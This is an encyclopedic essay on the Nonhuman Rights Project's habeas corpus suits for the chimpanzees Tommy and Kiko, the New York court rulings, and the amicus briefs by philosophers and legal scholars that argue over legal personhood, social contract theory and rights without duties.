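# The amicus briefs of philosophers and legal scholars for the Nonhuman Rights Project

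## The chimpanzee cases and the scholars who joined them

The Nonhuman Rights Project (NhRP) is an American nonprofit, founded by the lawyer Steven Wise, that sues on behalf of captive animals. It brought its first lawsuits in December 2013, for four chimpanzees in New York State, and later took up the case of Happy, an elephant in the Bronx Zoo. In each suit it asked for habeas corpus, which no American court had ever granted to an animal. This court order requires whoever holds a detainee to justify the detention.

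From 2015 onwards, several law professors, a civil liberties organisation and a group of seventeen philosophers filed amicus briefs supporting the NhRP. An amicus curiae ("friend of the court") brief is a written argument submitted by someone outside the case, which judges are free to ignore. Thirteen of the philosophers then expanded their brief into a book, *Chimpanzee Rights: The Philosophers' Brief* (2018).

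### Habeas corpus, persons and things

Habeas corpus is one of the oldest remedies in English and American law. Barbara Jaffe (2015), the trial judge in one of the chimpanzee cases, traced it in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Stanley* to an English enactment of 1166 and to clause 39 of Magna Carta. Her ruling also gives examples of how widely New Yorkers have used the writ. Prisoners file most petitions, but parents fighting over custody and psychiatric patients have also filed them, and one was filed on behalf of an elderly woman whose captors had taken her from her apartment and hidden her from her family.

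Article 70 of New York's Civil Practice Law and Rules sets the procedure for habeas corpus. It allows a petition from a "person" who is illegally detained, or from anyone acting for that person, but does not define "person". A judge who receives a petition can issue the writ, which requires the holder to bring the detainee to court. If the petitioner does not ask for that, the judge can instead sign an order to show cause, which requires the holder to explain why the detainee should not be released. The NhRP wanted the order to show cause, which gets the question argued without deciding the outcome. Most of the judges who saw the chimpanzee petitions would not sign one, so the owners did not have to defend the detention.

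The obstacle was the legal meaning of "person". As Jaffe explained, for the purpose of rights, American law divides everything into persons, which have rights and duties, and things, which have neither. Animals are property and so count as things, even though cruelty laws protect them. A legal person need not be a human being, since corporations are legal persons too. The division is not always strict. New York allows a pet to be the beneficiary of a trust, and a judge in a divorce case has weighed something like a dog's best interests in deciding who should keep it.

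Humans have also moved from being legal things towards being legal persons, sometimes through habeas corpus. L. Syd M Johnson, one of the seventeen philosophers, gives two examples in The Hastings Center's *Chimpanzees*: the release of the enslaved James Somerset in England in 1772, and the removal of a child from an abusive home in New York City in 1874. The NhRP hoped for a similar step, and its stated mission is to change the status of at least some animals from things to persons under the common law, which judges develop case by case.

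### Four chimpanzees

Tommy, who gave his name to the best-known case, lived alone in a cage in a shed on a used trailer lot in Gloversville, New York. *Tommy*, the Nonhuman Rights Project's history of his case, describes concrete walls painted to look like a jungle and a television for company. Kiko also lived alone, in a cement building in Niagara Falls that belonged to his owners. Stony Brook University had kept two younger chimpanzees, Hercules and Leo, since November 2010 to study how chimpanzees move.

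The NhRP argued that the detention itself was wrong, however comfortable, because chimpanzees are autonomous, meaning they can form their own goals and act to achieve them. It did not accuse any of the owners of breaking the law. With the petition for Hercules and Leo, it filed nine affidavits from primatologists, psychologists and other scientists on self-recognition in mirrors, the use of sign language, empathy, planning and grief. The courts hardly disputed any of this evidence.

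The appeals of 2017 and 2018 concerned only Tommy and Kiko. Hercules and Leo had left Stony Brook for a research centre in Louisiana, and in March 2018 they went to a sanctuary in Georgia. The NhRP eventually established that Tommy had also left New York, in 2015, though judges and philosophers continued for years to describe him as living there. He died in a Michigan zoo, apparently in February 2022.

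### Why the New York courts refused

New York's Supreme Court is, despite its name, a trial court. Appeals go to the Appellate Division, which has four regional departments, and then to the Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, which can decline to take a case.

The first three lawsuits all failed at trial level in December 2013. The judge in Tommy's case, Joseph Sise, listened to the argument for about an hour, praised it, and found that article 70 did not cover chimpanzees. The judge in Kiko's case also heard the NhRP and ruled against it. A Suffolk County judge turned down the petition for Hercules and Leo without a hearing, and the Second Department dismissed the appeal on a procedural point.

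The Third Department rejected Tommy's appeal on 4 December 2014. Peters (2014), in *People ex rel. Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery*, wrote for all five judges and gave two reasons. The first was that no case in New York law or English common law had treated an animal as a person for habeas corpus. Peters did not consider this decisive, because the writ is known for its "great flexibility and vague scope". The decision rested mainly on the second reason, that chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties.

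Peters wrote that rights have historically gone together with obligations. The idea comes from the social contract, in which society extends rights to its members and they agree, expressly or by implication, to accept responsibilities in return. Peters relied on two articles by Richard Cupp, a law professor at Pepperdine University, and on a definition in *Black's Law Dictionary* that ties legal personhood to both rights and duties. Peters reasoned that corporations qualify as legal persons because they bear legal duties, but that it would be inappropriate to give chimpanzees the right to liberty because they cannot bear such duties or be held legally accountable.

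Babies cannot bear duties either, a difficulty Peters addressed in a footnote. She wrote that some humans are less able to bear responsibility than others, but "collectively, human beings possess the unique ability" to do so, and that nothing in the decision should limit any human's rights. She added that the NhRP could ask the legislature for stronger protection for chimpanzees.

A month later, on 2 January 2015, the Fourth Department rejected Kiko's appeal. In the New York Supreme Court, Appellate Division's *Matter of The Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Presti* (2015), the judges held that, even if Kiko was a person, habeas corpus is for detainees who are entitled to immediate release, and the NhRP wanted him moved to a sanctuary. They compared the petition to those of prisoners who object to the conditions of their confinement rather than the confinement itself. This comparison seems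 slightly at odds with the Third Department's account of Tommy's case, where Peters noted that nobody had asked the court to assess Tommy's living conditions.

Hercules and Leo's case got further than the others. The NhRP filed for them again, this time in Manhattan, and Jaffe signed the order to show cause because earlier courts had not had "the benefit of input from both sides". The state attorney general's office defended the university at a hearing on 27 May 2015. On 29 July, Jaffe ruled for the NhRP on nearly every preliminary question. She held that the organisation could sue on the chimpanzees' behalf, that Manhattan was a proper place to do so, and that the earlier refusal in Suffolk County did not bar a second attempt. She was also not persuaded by the university's warning that a flood of animal cases would follow.

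The petition still failed. A New York trial judge must follow a decision of any department of the Appellate Division unless the judge's own department or the Court of Appeals has ruled on the point, or the departments conflict. Neither the First Department, which covers Manhattan, nor the Court of Appeals had ruled on whether a chimpanzee could be a person, so Jaffe was bound by the Third Department's decision in Tommy's case. Jaffe could disregard the Fourth Department on transfer to a sanctuary because the First Department had its own precedent on that question. Jaffe added that even without a binding precedent on personhood, the legislature or the Court of Appeals would be the better place to decide. The judge remarked of efforts to extend legal rights to chimpanzees that "some day they may even succeed".

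The NhRP filed new petitions in the same Manhattan court, for Tommy in December 2015 and for Kiko in January 2016. It added affidavits, including one from the primatologist Jane Goodall, to show that chimpanzees do bear duties and responsibilities. Jaffe declined to sign this time, and the appeals reached the First Department.

The philosophers mainly respond to that court's decision of 8 June 2017, *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery*, in which Webber (2017) again wrote for a unanimous panel of five. Webber first ruled against the NhRP on procedural grounds, because these were repeat petitions and nothing relevant had changed since the first ones. That was enough to dispose of the appeals, but Webber also addressed the rest of the argument. The court found that no precedent supported the NhRP and that chimpanzees' mental abilities did not amount to an ability to bear legal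 duties. It noted that the NhRP itself did not suggest that a chimpanzee could be fit to stand trial. The court added that even if habeas corpus were available to chimpanzees, it could not secure a transfer to a sanctuary.

The NhRP had argued that infants and comatose patients have rights but no duties. Webber replied that they are still human, and therefore "members of the human community". Webber answered the point about corporations similarly, reasoning that their property really belongs to their human shareholders. The NhRP had also cited a New Zealand river with legal personhood, which Webber thought irrelevant to New York. Webber called the NhRP's mission "certainly laudable" but left it to the legislature, as the 2014 decision had.

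### The supporting briefs

The first scholar to write in support was Justin Marceau, a law professor at the University of Denver and a former federal public defender who specialised in habeas corpus. After the 2014 ruling, the NhRP asked the Court of Appeals to take Tommy's case. In *Letter Brief of Amicus Curiae Justin Marceau*, Marceau (2015) urged the judges to agree so that he could bring together other habeas scholars for a full brief. Laurence Tribe, the Harvard constitutional lawyer, followed within weeks. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Harvard Law Professor Laurence H. Tribe Submits Amicus Curiae “Letter-Brief* (2015) quotes Tribe's complaint that the Third Department had relied on a "fundamentally flawed definition of legal personhood". The NhRP also submitted Tribe's letter to Jaffe.

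The Center for Constitutional Rights, which had represented detainees at Guantánamo Bay, joined next. In *Letter Brief of Amicus Curiae in support of Nonhuman Rights Project*, its lawyers Meeropol and Azmy offered the court their experience with the writ of habeas corpus. The Court of Appeals declined to hear the case on 1 September 2015.

Marceau filed jointly with Samuel Wiseman, then at Florida State University, in the appeals to the First Department. Lauren Choplin, writing for the NhRP, summarises their filing in *Habeas Corpus Scholars Support Tommy’s and Kiko’s Habeas Petitions* and Tribe's in *Laurence H. Tribe Supports Tommy and Kiko Habeas Petitions*. Cupp, whose articles had shaped the 2014 ruling, filed an opposing brief.

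The lawyers wrote briefs again in early 2018, when the NhRP made a second request to the Court of Appeals. *Habeas Corpus Experts Offer Support for Chimpanzee Rights Cases* (Choplin, 2018) lists their briefs alongside the philosophers'. Choplin reports in *Habeas corpus scholars, philosophers support elephant rights case* that most of the same people supported the NhRP again in its case for Happy, an elephant.

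| Date | Brief by | Case and court | Main point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 April 2015 | Marceau | Tommy, Court of Appeals | The case matters to the whole development of habeas corpus |
| 8 May 2015 | Tribe | Tommy, Court of Appeals | The Third Department misunderstood the writ and legal personhood |
| 28 May 2015 | Meeropol and Azmy, for the Center for Constitutional Rights | Tommy, Court of Appeals | Authority to hear a challenge is separate from the duty to order release |
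| 5 December 2016 | Marceau and Wiseman | Tommy and Kiko, First Department | Captive animals resemble innocent prisoners |
| 7 December 2016 | Tribe | Tommy and Kiko, First Department | An autonomous being may challenge its detention, even if the detention proves lawful |
| 23 February 2018 | Seventeen philosophers | Tommy and Kiko, Court of Appeals | The courts used inconsistent definitions of "person" |
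| 2 March 2018 | Tribe | Tommy and Kiko, Court of Appeals | Renews the 2016 argument |
| By 8 March 2018 | Marceau and Wiseman | Tommy and Kiko, Court of Appeals | The writ has helped to end unjust practices before |
| By 8 March 2018 | Center for Constitutional Rights | Tommy and Kiko, Court of Appeals | Judges should examine the owners' authority, as they did the president's over Guantánamo |
| 2020 | Marceau and Wiseman | Happy, First Department | The writ should reach other cognitively complex beings |
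| 2020 | Twelve philosophers | Happy, First Department | Happy is a nonhuman person and should go to a sanctuary |
| 2020 | Tribe | Happy, First Department | New York has a tradition of widening the circle of rights holders |

The philosophers submitted their brief on 23 February 2018 and released it to the public on the 26th, according to Dalhousie University's *Philosophers Offer Support for Chimpanzee Rights Cases* (2018). The brief's cover also has the 23rd, but *Philosophers’ Brief on Chimpanzee Personhood*, by Fenton and Johnson, two of the signatories, dates the filing to the 26th.

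### How the philosophers came together

The group grew out of a screening of *Unlocking the Cage* (2016), a documentary about the NhRP's preparations and its first two years in court. Wise sometimes appeared at screenings, and Andrews, Comstock and colleagues recall in *Chimpanzee Rights* that after one screening he met Andrew Fenton and Letitia Meynell, both philosophers at Dalhousie University in Halifax, Nova Scotia, to discuss conceptual and logical problems in the rulings.

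Fenton remembers a slightly earlier start. In an interview with Choplin in *Chimpanzee Rights*, he says that at a symposium at Emory University in February 2017 he asked Wise how philosophers could be more useful to people trying to get animals into sanctuaries. Wise suggested an amicus brief. Within a month Wise was in Halifax for a panel on the film, and the three of them discussed the idea over breakfast the next day. By the autumn they had a working group of seventeen from universities in Canada and the United States.

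*Proposed Brief by Amici Curiae Philosophers in Support of the Petitioner-Appellant* (Andrews, Comstock and colleagues, 2018) lists its signatories' expertise as animal ethics, animal political theory, the philosophy of animal cognition and behaviour, and the philosophy of biology. Kristin Andrews works on animal minds and once spent a year assisting with language research at a dolphin laboratory. Johnson is a bioethicist who studies severe brain injury and came to the case through the courts' efforts to keep counting infants and comatose patients as persons. The signatories did not share a theory, and some doubted that "person" was a useful concept in philosophy at all. According to Andrews, they looked for premises that everyone could accept and argued from those. Johnson recalls strong disagreements that they settled by trying out different wordings.

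The book began when an editorial contact at Routledge approached Andrews. Court rules had kept the brief short, and the group had material left over. James Rocha, Bernard Rollin, Adam Shriver and Rebecca Walker signed the brief but did not go on to the book. The only explanation in the acknowledgements is that they "were unable to follow us". Rocha and Rollin, at least, evidently still supported the cause, since they signed the brief for Happy two years later. All twelve signatories of that brief had signed the one for Tommy and Kiko.

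The brief and the book follow the same plan. In both, the philosophers examine four conceptions of personhood and ask whether each one really excludes Tommy and Kiko. They find three in the rulings, based on species, social contract and community, and take the fourth, based on mental capacities, from the NhRP's own case. They don't offer a theory of what a person is in either work.

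## Whether species, community or mental capacities make someone a person

Andrews and colleagues examine conceptions of personhood based on species, community and mental capacities. They start from the commitments that every human being is a person from birth to death and that no human being's personhood ranks below another's. They then ask whether any conception that respects both commitments gives a principled reason to exclude chimpanzees.

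### Species

Under the species membership conception, every human being is a person, and nothing else is except legal devices such as corporations. The philosophers object that *Homo sapiens* is a biological category, which cannot settle a moral question by itself. It could do so only if there were a shared human nature, made up of unchanging traits that every human has and no other animal has.

The philosophers argue that evolution rules out defining the human species by a set of traits. No trait is necessary for being human, because members of a species vary, and natural selection depends on that variation. Infants lack language, rationality and morality, and some people never acquire them. No trait is sufficient either, because related species have so much in common. Crows and octopuses use tools, and humans share 98 to 99 per cent of their genome with chimpanzees. Traits also change.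 The ability to digest milk sugar in adulthood evolved in central Europe only about 7,500 years ago. The philosophers accept that a few features, such as common ancestry, belong only to humans living now, but they see no moral importance in those features.

Biologists also draw the boundaries of species partly by choice, and have proposed at least twenty definitions of "species". Humans and chimpanzees are about as closely related as African and Asian elephants. Carl Linnaeus, who founded the modern system of classification, admitted in a 1747 letter that he knew of no scientific feature that would put humans and apes in separate genera, and that he feared the theologians' reaction if he put them in the same one. If Neanderthals had survived, scientists could reasonably have classed them either with modern humans or apart from them, and it would be odd if their rights depended on that choice.

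The philosophers conclude that capacities are what matter morally. A judge who knows that someone is human can predict, usually correctly, that they have the relevant capacities. Laws often rely on rough predictors, such as age for maturity. But a rough predictor is a poor reason to turn Tommy away when the courts hardly disputed the direct evidence about chimpanzees' minds.

The philosophers also distrust biological rankings because of their history. European naturalists placed Europeans at the top of a "Great Chain of Being" and usually put Africans next to the apes. Later scientists used supposed natural differences to justify denying rights to non-white people and women.

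This history makes it risky for the NhRP's lawyers to cite the freeing of enslaved people as a precedent. The legal scholar Angela Harris calls it tone-deaf to set a chained slave beside a chained animal, because the image exploits the racism that animal advocates say they reject. Sunaura Taylor, who writes on disability and animals, warns that comparing animals with intellectually disabled people harms both groups by measuring them against the abilities of typical humans. Andrews and colleagues take these objections seriously. They say they want to widen the concept of a person without excluding any human, and they reject any conception that would exclude some. But they still draw comparisons with humans, using the history of habeas corpus for enslaved people and children.

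### Belonging to a rational kind

One can defend rights for all humans, and only humans, without claiming that every human can reason. McMahan (2005), in *Our Fellow Creatures*, calls this strategy the "nature-of-the-kind argument" and finds it in the work of the philosophers John Finnis, Thomas Scanlon and Carl Cohen. They hold that humans who cannot reason still have full moral status because reasoning is characteristic of their kind. On this view, even a baby born without cerebral hemispheres has the same status as other humans, because having cerebral hemispheres is part of human nature.

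The evidence from biology does not refute this argument, because rationality can be typical of a species even if the species varies, changes and has no essence. Andrews and colleagues say that when members of a species typically share some important capacity, it is the capacity that matters morally, but defenders of the argument could agree. The dispute is over whether an individual can have rights because of capacities that only others of its kind have, and the philosophers do not address that directly in the book.

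McMahan argues that a trait does not become part of an individual's nature just because most humans have it. If someone can lack the trait and still be human, it is not part of what makes anyone human. He tests the opposing view on a case where it would make someone worse off. Suppose that all humans are born with original sin and deserve hell unless Jesus saves them, but God created one woman without it, in a society that has never heard of Jesus. If typical humans determine her nature, she deserves hell too. McMahan expects most people to think that a just God would consider whether she is actually sinful.

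Nobis (2004), one of the book's co-authors, had already criticised Cohen's version in *Carl Cohen’s ‘Kind’ Arguments For Animal Rights and Against Human Rights*. Nobis points out that normal adults can make pasta, but nobody concludes that infants are pasta-makers. By Cohen's reasoning, a student who failed every test could pass because the rest of the class was passing. Nobis adds that the same strategy would give animals rights, because every animal belongs to some kind, such as sentient beings, that has morally capable members.

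Lee and George (2008), in *The Nature and Basis of Human Dignity*, avoid part of this criticism by arguing that each individual human has a rational nature, meaning a natural capacity for conceptual thought and free choice, even if immaturity or disability prevents its use. In their view, being human is sufficient for full moral worth, but the criterion is having a rational nature, so rational extraterrestrials or another rational species on Earth would have full moral worth too. Their main reason for choosing this criterion is that it gives all humans equal worth. Intelligence and self-awareness come in degrees, so if these conferred worth, some people would have more of it than others, and some animals would have more than some humans.

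This version depends on whether a human whose brain can never support rational thought still has a natural capacity for it. McMahan assumes that some humans have neither the relevant capacities nor the potential for them, because it would be surprising if every human brain either lacked consciousness entirely or supported a mind beyond any ape's. *Having a Rational Nature as the Basis for Being a Subject* (Lee 2017) defends the view against this objection. A brain scan could not settle the matter, because one side would say that the damage blocks a capacity and the other that the capacity is absent.

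Christine Korsgaard, a philosopher who supports animal rights, has a different complaint about comparing animals with impaired humans. In *Fellow Creatures*, quoted in *marginal cases on trial*, she objects to treating a living thing as "a heap of properties", from which one could subtract rationality and leave everything else unchanged. This is a fair warning about any checklist of traits, including the philosophers' checklist for capacities, but it gives no reason to deny chimpanzees rights of their own.

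### Community

The First Department's appeal to the "human community" can be read with the emphasis on either word. If the emphasis is on "human", this is the species membership conception again. Andrews and colleagues therefore consider what follows if it is on "community", and distinguish personhood-by-proxy from social personhood.

In personhood-by-proxy, people with the required capacities are persons in their own right, and they extend the same protection to others they care about. The philosopher Jan Narveson calls them "charter members" of the moral club. Tommy and Kiko could benefit because many humans care about them, as the existence of the NhRP shows. Many other humans do not care about them, but disabled people have faced the same indifference, and the idea is meant to protect those whose standing is uncertain. The philosophers do not recommend it, because it creates two ranks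 of persons and makes the standing of disabled people depend on the goodwill of others, who have sometimes sterilised them instead of protecting them.

All persons have the same rank in social personhood, because everyone becomes a person through relationships with other persons. The philosophers find versions of this idea in the Ubuntu philosophy of southern Africa and in some Indigenous, feminist and disability thought. Even adults who seem self-sufficient owe their abilities to the people who raised and taught them. Tommy and Kiko never had the chance to grow up among wild chimpanzees. Humans brought them into human society and made them dependent on human care, so they can develop as persons partly through relationships with humans.

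An obvious objection is that Tommy lived alone in a shed and barely belonged to any community. The philosophers reply that humans caused his isolation and should not be able to use it against him. That is a good argument that humans owed him company, but someone could accept it without thinking he was a person. The philosophers also accept that dogs, cats, cows and chickens would probably qualify as persons on the same grounds, which goes well beyond what the NhRP asked the courts to decide.

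The philosophers test the limits of personhood-by-proxy and social personhood with Aibo, a robot dog that Sony first made in 1999. Some owners grieved when their robots broke down and Sony no longer made the parts, and a Buddhist temple in Japan held funerals for a hundred of the robots. An Aibo might qualify for personhood-by-proxy, which depends only on the feelings of recognised persons. The philosophers note that some readers will think this proves the idea absurd. An Aibo does not qualify for social personhood, because isolation can harm only a being with some inner life, which an Aibo lacks. Even social personhood therefore depends partly on mental capacities.

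A judge could also compare the human community to a family, whose members owe one another special treatment. Scanlon suggests that being "of human born" is a strong reason to treat someone as other humans are treated. McMahan replies that belonging to the same species is a purely biological relation, closer to belonging to the same race than to being someone's parent. This relation would also give reasons only to humans, so Martians with a moral sense would have no such reason of their own to treat a severely impaired human better than an animal.

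### Ten capacities and a cluster

For the capacities conception, Andrews and colleagues list ten traits that Western philosophers have often connected with personhood: sentience, emotions, autonomy, self-awareness, sociality, language, rationality, narrative self-constitution, morality and meaning-making. Narrative self-constitution means thinking of oneself as a character with a past and a future, and meaning-making is having a sense of what makes a life worth living.

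If a person had to have all ten traits, many humans would not qualify. Newborns, for example, have no language or life story. The philosophers therefore treat "person" as a cluster concept, which applies to anyone who has enough of the traits, with no single trait required. Different humans can then be persons through different combinations of traits, and so can members of other species. But the philosophers do not say how many traits are enough. Lee and George think any such threshold is arbitrary, and the cluster concept does not remove that difficulty.

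The NhRP claims that autonomy is sufficient for personhood, though not necessary. To defend this claim, the philosophers use a definition from the bioethicist Tom Beauchamp and the psychologist Victoria Wobber, under which an action is autonomous if the individual initiates it intentionally, with adequate information and free of controlling influences. Acting intentionally requires goals, which emotions help to form. Being informed requires learning and inference, which draw on sentience and rationality. Self-awareness helps an individual realise what it still needs to find out. On their account, an autonomous being therefore has several of the ten traits, which is enough to make it a person.

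Some of these links are weaker than the conclusion requires. Emotions may help form goals without being essential, and the philosophers write only that rational processes "can be entangled with" setting goals. These gaps matter less for chimpanzees, because there is separate evidence for most of the traits.

### The evidence about chimpanzees

As evidence of autonomy, Andrews and colleagues cite a version of the marshmallow test, in which chimpanzees could have a snack at once or wait for a larger one. The chimpanzees passed up the immediate snack and distracted themselves to make the wait easier. They also cite a study of a male chimpanzee in a zoo who planned ahead to throw stones at visitors who annoyed him. Because this study concerns a single animal, it is better evidence of what a chimpanzee can do than of what most chimpanzees do.

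Other experiments test chimpanzees' understanding of minds. In a false belief test, the subject has to predict the behaviour of someone who is mistaken, for example about where an object is. Psychologists long regarded passing it as a sign of understanding that others have minds, and the philosophers cite two studies, from 2016 and 2017, in which apes passed. Wild chimpanzees warn companions who do not know about a nearby snake, but not those who already know. Some chimpanzees, but not all, also pass the mirror test, in which a researcher secretly marks the subject's body and checks whether it touches the mark more often when it has a mirror.

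This evidence is also relevant to the rational-nature view. Lee and George describe other animals as "thoroughly tied to the here and now", which is hard to reconcile with animals waiting for a larger snack or preparing to throw stones. But Lee and George also require a grasp of general concepts, which these studies do not establish. The closest evidence in the book comes from experiments in which apes recognised the abstract relations "same" and "different".

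The philosophers acknowledge one dissenter, the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who concluded from experiments on captive chimpanzees that they lack reciprocity, joint action and cooperation. In response, the philosophers cite field research in which chimpanzees hunted monkeys together and seemed to take account of past favours when sharing food. They expect further research to show how far chimpanzees resemble humans in this respect. The disagreement is mainly about sociality, so Tomasello could be right without undermining the argument from autonomy.

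The philosophers' survey of the evidence has some weaknesses. They cite a study of bonobos to support the claim that chimpanzees can tell helpers from hinderers. They also cite no tests of Tommy or Kiko, and infer their abilities from research on other chimpanzees. The philosophers accept using species as a predictor in this way, but the prediction may be less reliable for animals kept alone for years.

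### How demanding autonomy is

Korsgaard has a much more demanding conception of autonomy. A frightened animal is aware of something fearful and runs from it. A rational being is also aware that she is afraid and that her fear inclines her to run, so she can ask whether the fear gives her a good reason to run. Korsgaard thinks other animals cannot ask this and so are not autonomous in her sense.

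Andrews and colleagues reply that young children would not be autonomous by Korsgaard's standard either, though they form preferences and act on them. They add that adults rarely examine their reasons when making moral judgments, and that psychologists have found people inventing reasons for what they did. This second reply is weaker, since people can have an ability they seldom use. The philosophers compare the standard to requiring poetry as proof of language, when poetry is only the highest form of language.

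They also want to allow for a middle ground between automatic behaviour and full self-examination. Harvester ants carry their dead to a refuse pile in response to oleic acid, which ant corpses give off. When the biologist E. O. Wilson put the acid on live ants, their nestmates carried them off too, even though they were still moving. Chimpanzees can adjust what they do to what they know, so their behaviour is clearly less automatic than the ants'.

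Autonomy owes much of its standing in ethics to Immanuel Kant, who meant something closer to Korsgaard's sense of the word. The philosophers cite Kant to explain why autonomy matters, but use a weaker definition when they apply it to chimpanzees. They therefore need another reason to think that the weaker kind makes someone a person, and that reason has to come from the cluster concept.

### Five cases compared

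The philosophers apply the conceptions in detail to Tommy, Kiko and the Aibo. The other answers below follow from their definitions.

| | Species membership | Personhood-by-proxy | Social personhood | Capacities (cluster concept) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical adult | Yes | Yes, in their own right | Yes | Yes |
| Newborn | Yes | Yes, if recognised persons care | Yes | Probably, through sentience, emotions and sociality |
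| Permanently comatose human | Yes | Yes, if recognised persons care | Uncertain | Doubtful, may have none of the ten traits |
| Tommy | No | Yes, because people care about him | Yes | Yes |
| Aibo | No | Perhaps | No | No |

The permanently comatose patient is the hardest case for the philosophers. They say that a cluster concept need not exclude any human, "depending on the list of capacities", but their own list contains nothing that a patient without any awareness clearly has. Social personhood has a similar problem, because the Aibo doesn't qualify as a person on the grounds that isolation cannot harm it, and isolation may not harm this patient either.

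The philosophers do write that social personhood applies to "the kinds of beings who can be harmed" by isolation. That could include the patient as a member of a kind that isolation normally harms, but this reading relies on the nature-of-the-kind argument again. They could instead appeal to the patient's past abilities and relationships, but that would not cover someone who had been unconscious since birth.

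### The main claim

According to The Hastings Center's *Chimpanzees Persons or Things*, the original brief's thesis was that, because humans are so diverse, no nonarbitrary conception of personhood can include all of them and exclude all other animals. In the book, Andrews and colleagues state the thesis more carefully, saying that no conception includes all the humans it should, in the way it should, and excludes animals such as chimpanzees.

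The philosophers' main claim is that no conception of personhood includes all humans "in the way it should" and excludes chimpanzees. Species membership includes all humans and excludes chimpanzees, so the claim depends on rejecting it as arbitrary. The words "in the way it should" rule out a version of personhood-by-proxy limited to humans, since disabled people would not be persons in their own right. The claim also covers every possible conception, although the philosophers examine four. If Lee and George are right, their conception is a counterexample, because it includes all humans equally and excludes chimpanzees unless they too have a rational nature. The claim therefore depends on a good reply to Lee and George, and the fullest replies are in the articles by McMahan and Nobis, outside the book.

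The philosophers offer no theory of their own, so the claim is also purely negative, and could hold even if no conception of personhood included the comatose patient. It would then show only that the courts had no consistent reason for excluding Tommy. The philosophers conclude that he is a person by relying on the law's division between persons and things and adding that he is plainly not a thing.

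### Sentient beings as a third category

That last step would be weaker if the law had a third category between things and persons, as some critics of the NhRP have proposed. France added animals to its civil code as sentient beings in 2015, and Quebec and Colombia passed similar laws the same year. Mexico City's 2017 constitution recognises animals as sentient beings with inherent dignity.

Andrews and colleagues doubt that the label "sentient being" has achieved much so far. The French reform still treats animals as property, except where specific laws protect them. The philosophers argue that if sentient beings had rights to liberty and freedom from torture, they would hardly differ from persons with respect to those rights. If sentient beings lacked these rights, the philosophers doubt that the category would be ethically acceptable. They also worry that governments could use it to downgrade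 some humans. They accept that the category might benefit animals, but would still want the law to recognise Tommy and Kiko as persons.

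## Whether a person must bear duties, and who may ask for habeas corpus

The Third Department refused Tommy's petition mainly because it thought that rights come in exchange for duties and that chimpanzees cannot bear duties. Andrews and colleagues reply that, for the classic social contract theorists, persons and rights exist before the contract, and that many humans have rights but no duties.

### What the social contract creates

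Thomas Hobbes, John Locke and Jean-Jacques Rousseau imagined people living without a government and asked why they would agree to set one up. The philosophers' brief points out that these people must already be persons, able to reason and to govern themselves, or their consent would have no authority. The social contract then makes them citizens. The Fourteenth Amendment also distinguishes persons from citizens, and foreigners in the United States have a right to bodily liberty without the full rights of citizenship. The NhRP asked the courts to recognise Tommy and Kiko as persons, not as citizens.

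This shows only that someone can be a person without making the contract, like an adult who refuses to join or an infant who cannot. It doesn't prove that chimpanzees are among the persons who exist before the contract.

In all three theories, people also have some rights before the contract. Locke thought that people own what they have worked on and form a government to protect that property. Rousseau thought that if the contract dissolved, everyone would get their natural liberty back. In Hobbes, people start with unlimited freedom and give up nearly all of it in return for the ruler's protection, but keep the right to life. The philosophers add that the US Constitution aims to "secure" the blessings of liberty, not to create them.

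This is a good answer to the court's history, but it helps chimpanzees less. Rousseau's "Man is born free" and the Declaration of Independence's "all men are created equal" are both about humans. Tommy also needed a right that put a duty on his owners. Hobbes's natural rights don't do this, because if everyone is free to do whatever they think will keep them alive, nobody has a duty to leave anyone else alone.

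The philosophers also reply that infants, and people found not guilty by reason of insanity, are persons with rights even though they cannot be held to account for what they do. This reply does not depend on an interpretation of Hobbes or Locke. The Third Department had answered that human beings can bear duties "collectively". Tribe (2018), in *Proposed Brief by Amicus Curiae Laurence H. Tribe*, objects that an infant has no duties, even if other humans can bear them. The court can then explain the infant's rights only by the infant's species, so its argument no longer depends on duties.

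### Choosing rules without knowing one's species

The philosophers can draw on John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to make a social contract argument for chimpanzees. Rawls asks which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own race, gender, class or talents. They would have reason to protect people who cannot reason, since they might be among them. Rawls was unclear about whether this protection requires a life plan and a sense of justice. In some passages he seems to require both, and in others he treats them as sufficient but not necessary.

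The philosopher Mark Rowlands argued in 1997 that the choosers should not know their species either, because nobody has earned being born human. Martha Nussbaum, in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), doubts that this can work. She objects that social contract theories start from parties with equal power, when power is unequal among humans and between humans and animals. She would base justice for animals on their capacities instead.

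Andrews and colleagues side with Rowlands over Nussbaum, but say the disagreement matters little. If Nussbaum is right, they would drop social contract theory for something more inclusive. That reply will satisfy only readers who already think any theory that excludes chimpanzees must be wrong. The philosophers also write that the choosers would extend justice to everyone who "merits moral and legal consideration", which leaves open whether chimpanzees merit it.

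### A mistake in the dictionary

The Third Department also used a definition of a person as a subject of "legal rights and duties". *Black's Law Dictionary* had taken it from John Salmond's textbook *Jurisprudence*. In 2017 the NhRP found the tenth edition in the Library of Congress and saw that Salmond had written "rights or duties". By that definition, a being with rights but no duties can be a person.

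The NhRP wrote to the dictionary's editor-in-chief, who agreed to correct the mistake. It also filed a motion to inform the First Department, which had heard the appeals for Tommy and Kiko but not yet ruled. The court denied the motion. Tribe writes in his brief for Happy, *Brief for Amicus Curiae Laurence H. Tribe in Support of Petitioner-Appellant*, that the correction appeared in the dictionary's eleventh edition in 2019.

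In 2018 Tribe wrote that the Third Department had relied "primarily" on the dictionary. In 2020 he changed this to "in part", which is fairer, since the court also relied on its social contract argument and Cupp's articles. Salmond's wording doesn't settle Tommy's case either, because it makes anyone with rights a person without specifying who can have rights.

### Whose duty goes with a right

Tribe's main argument about duties comes from Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld, an American legal theorist who complained in 1913 that lawyers used the word "right" for several different things. Hohfeld reserved it for a claim against someone else. If X has a right that Y stay off X's land, Y has a duty to X to stay off it. Rights and duties go together, as the court said, but the duty belongs to Y, and X need not owe anything in return.

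Legal theorists disagree about what makes X the holder of a right against Y. Under the interest theory, X must have interests that Y's duty serves. Under the will theory, X must be able, and legally authorised, to enforce or waive Y's duty. The duty not to injure an infant serves the infant's interests, so the infant has a right under the interest theory, but not under the will theory, because the infant cannot enforce or waive the duty. The same applies to a chimpanzee protected by a cruelty law.

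| | Rights under the interest theory | Rights under the will theory | Legal person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infant | Yes | No | Yes |
| Comatose adult | Yes | No | Yes |
| Enslaved adult in the United States | Yes | Some, such as appealing a criminal conviction | Not for most purposes |
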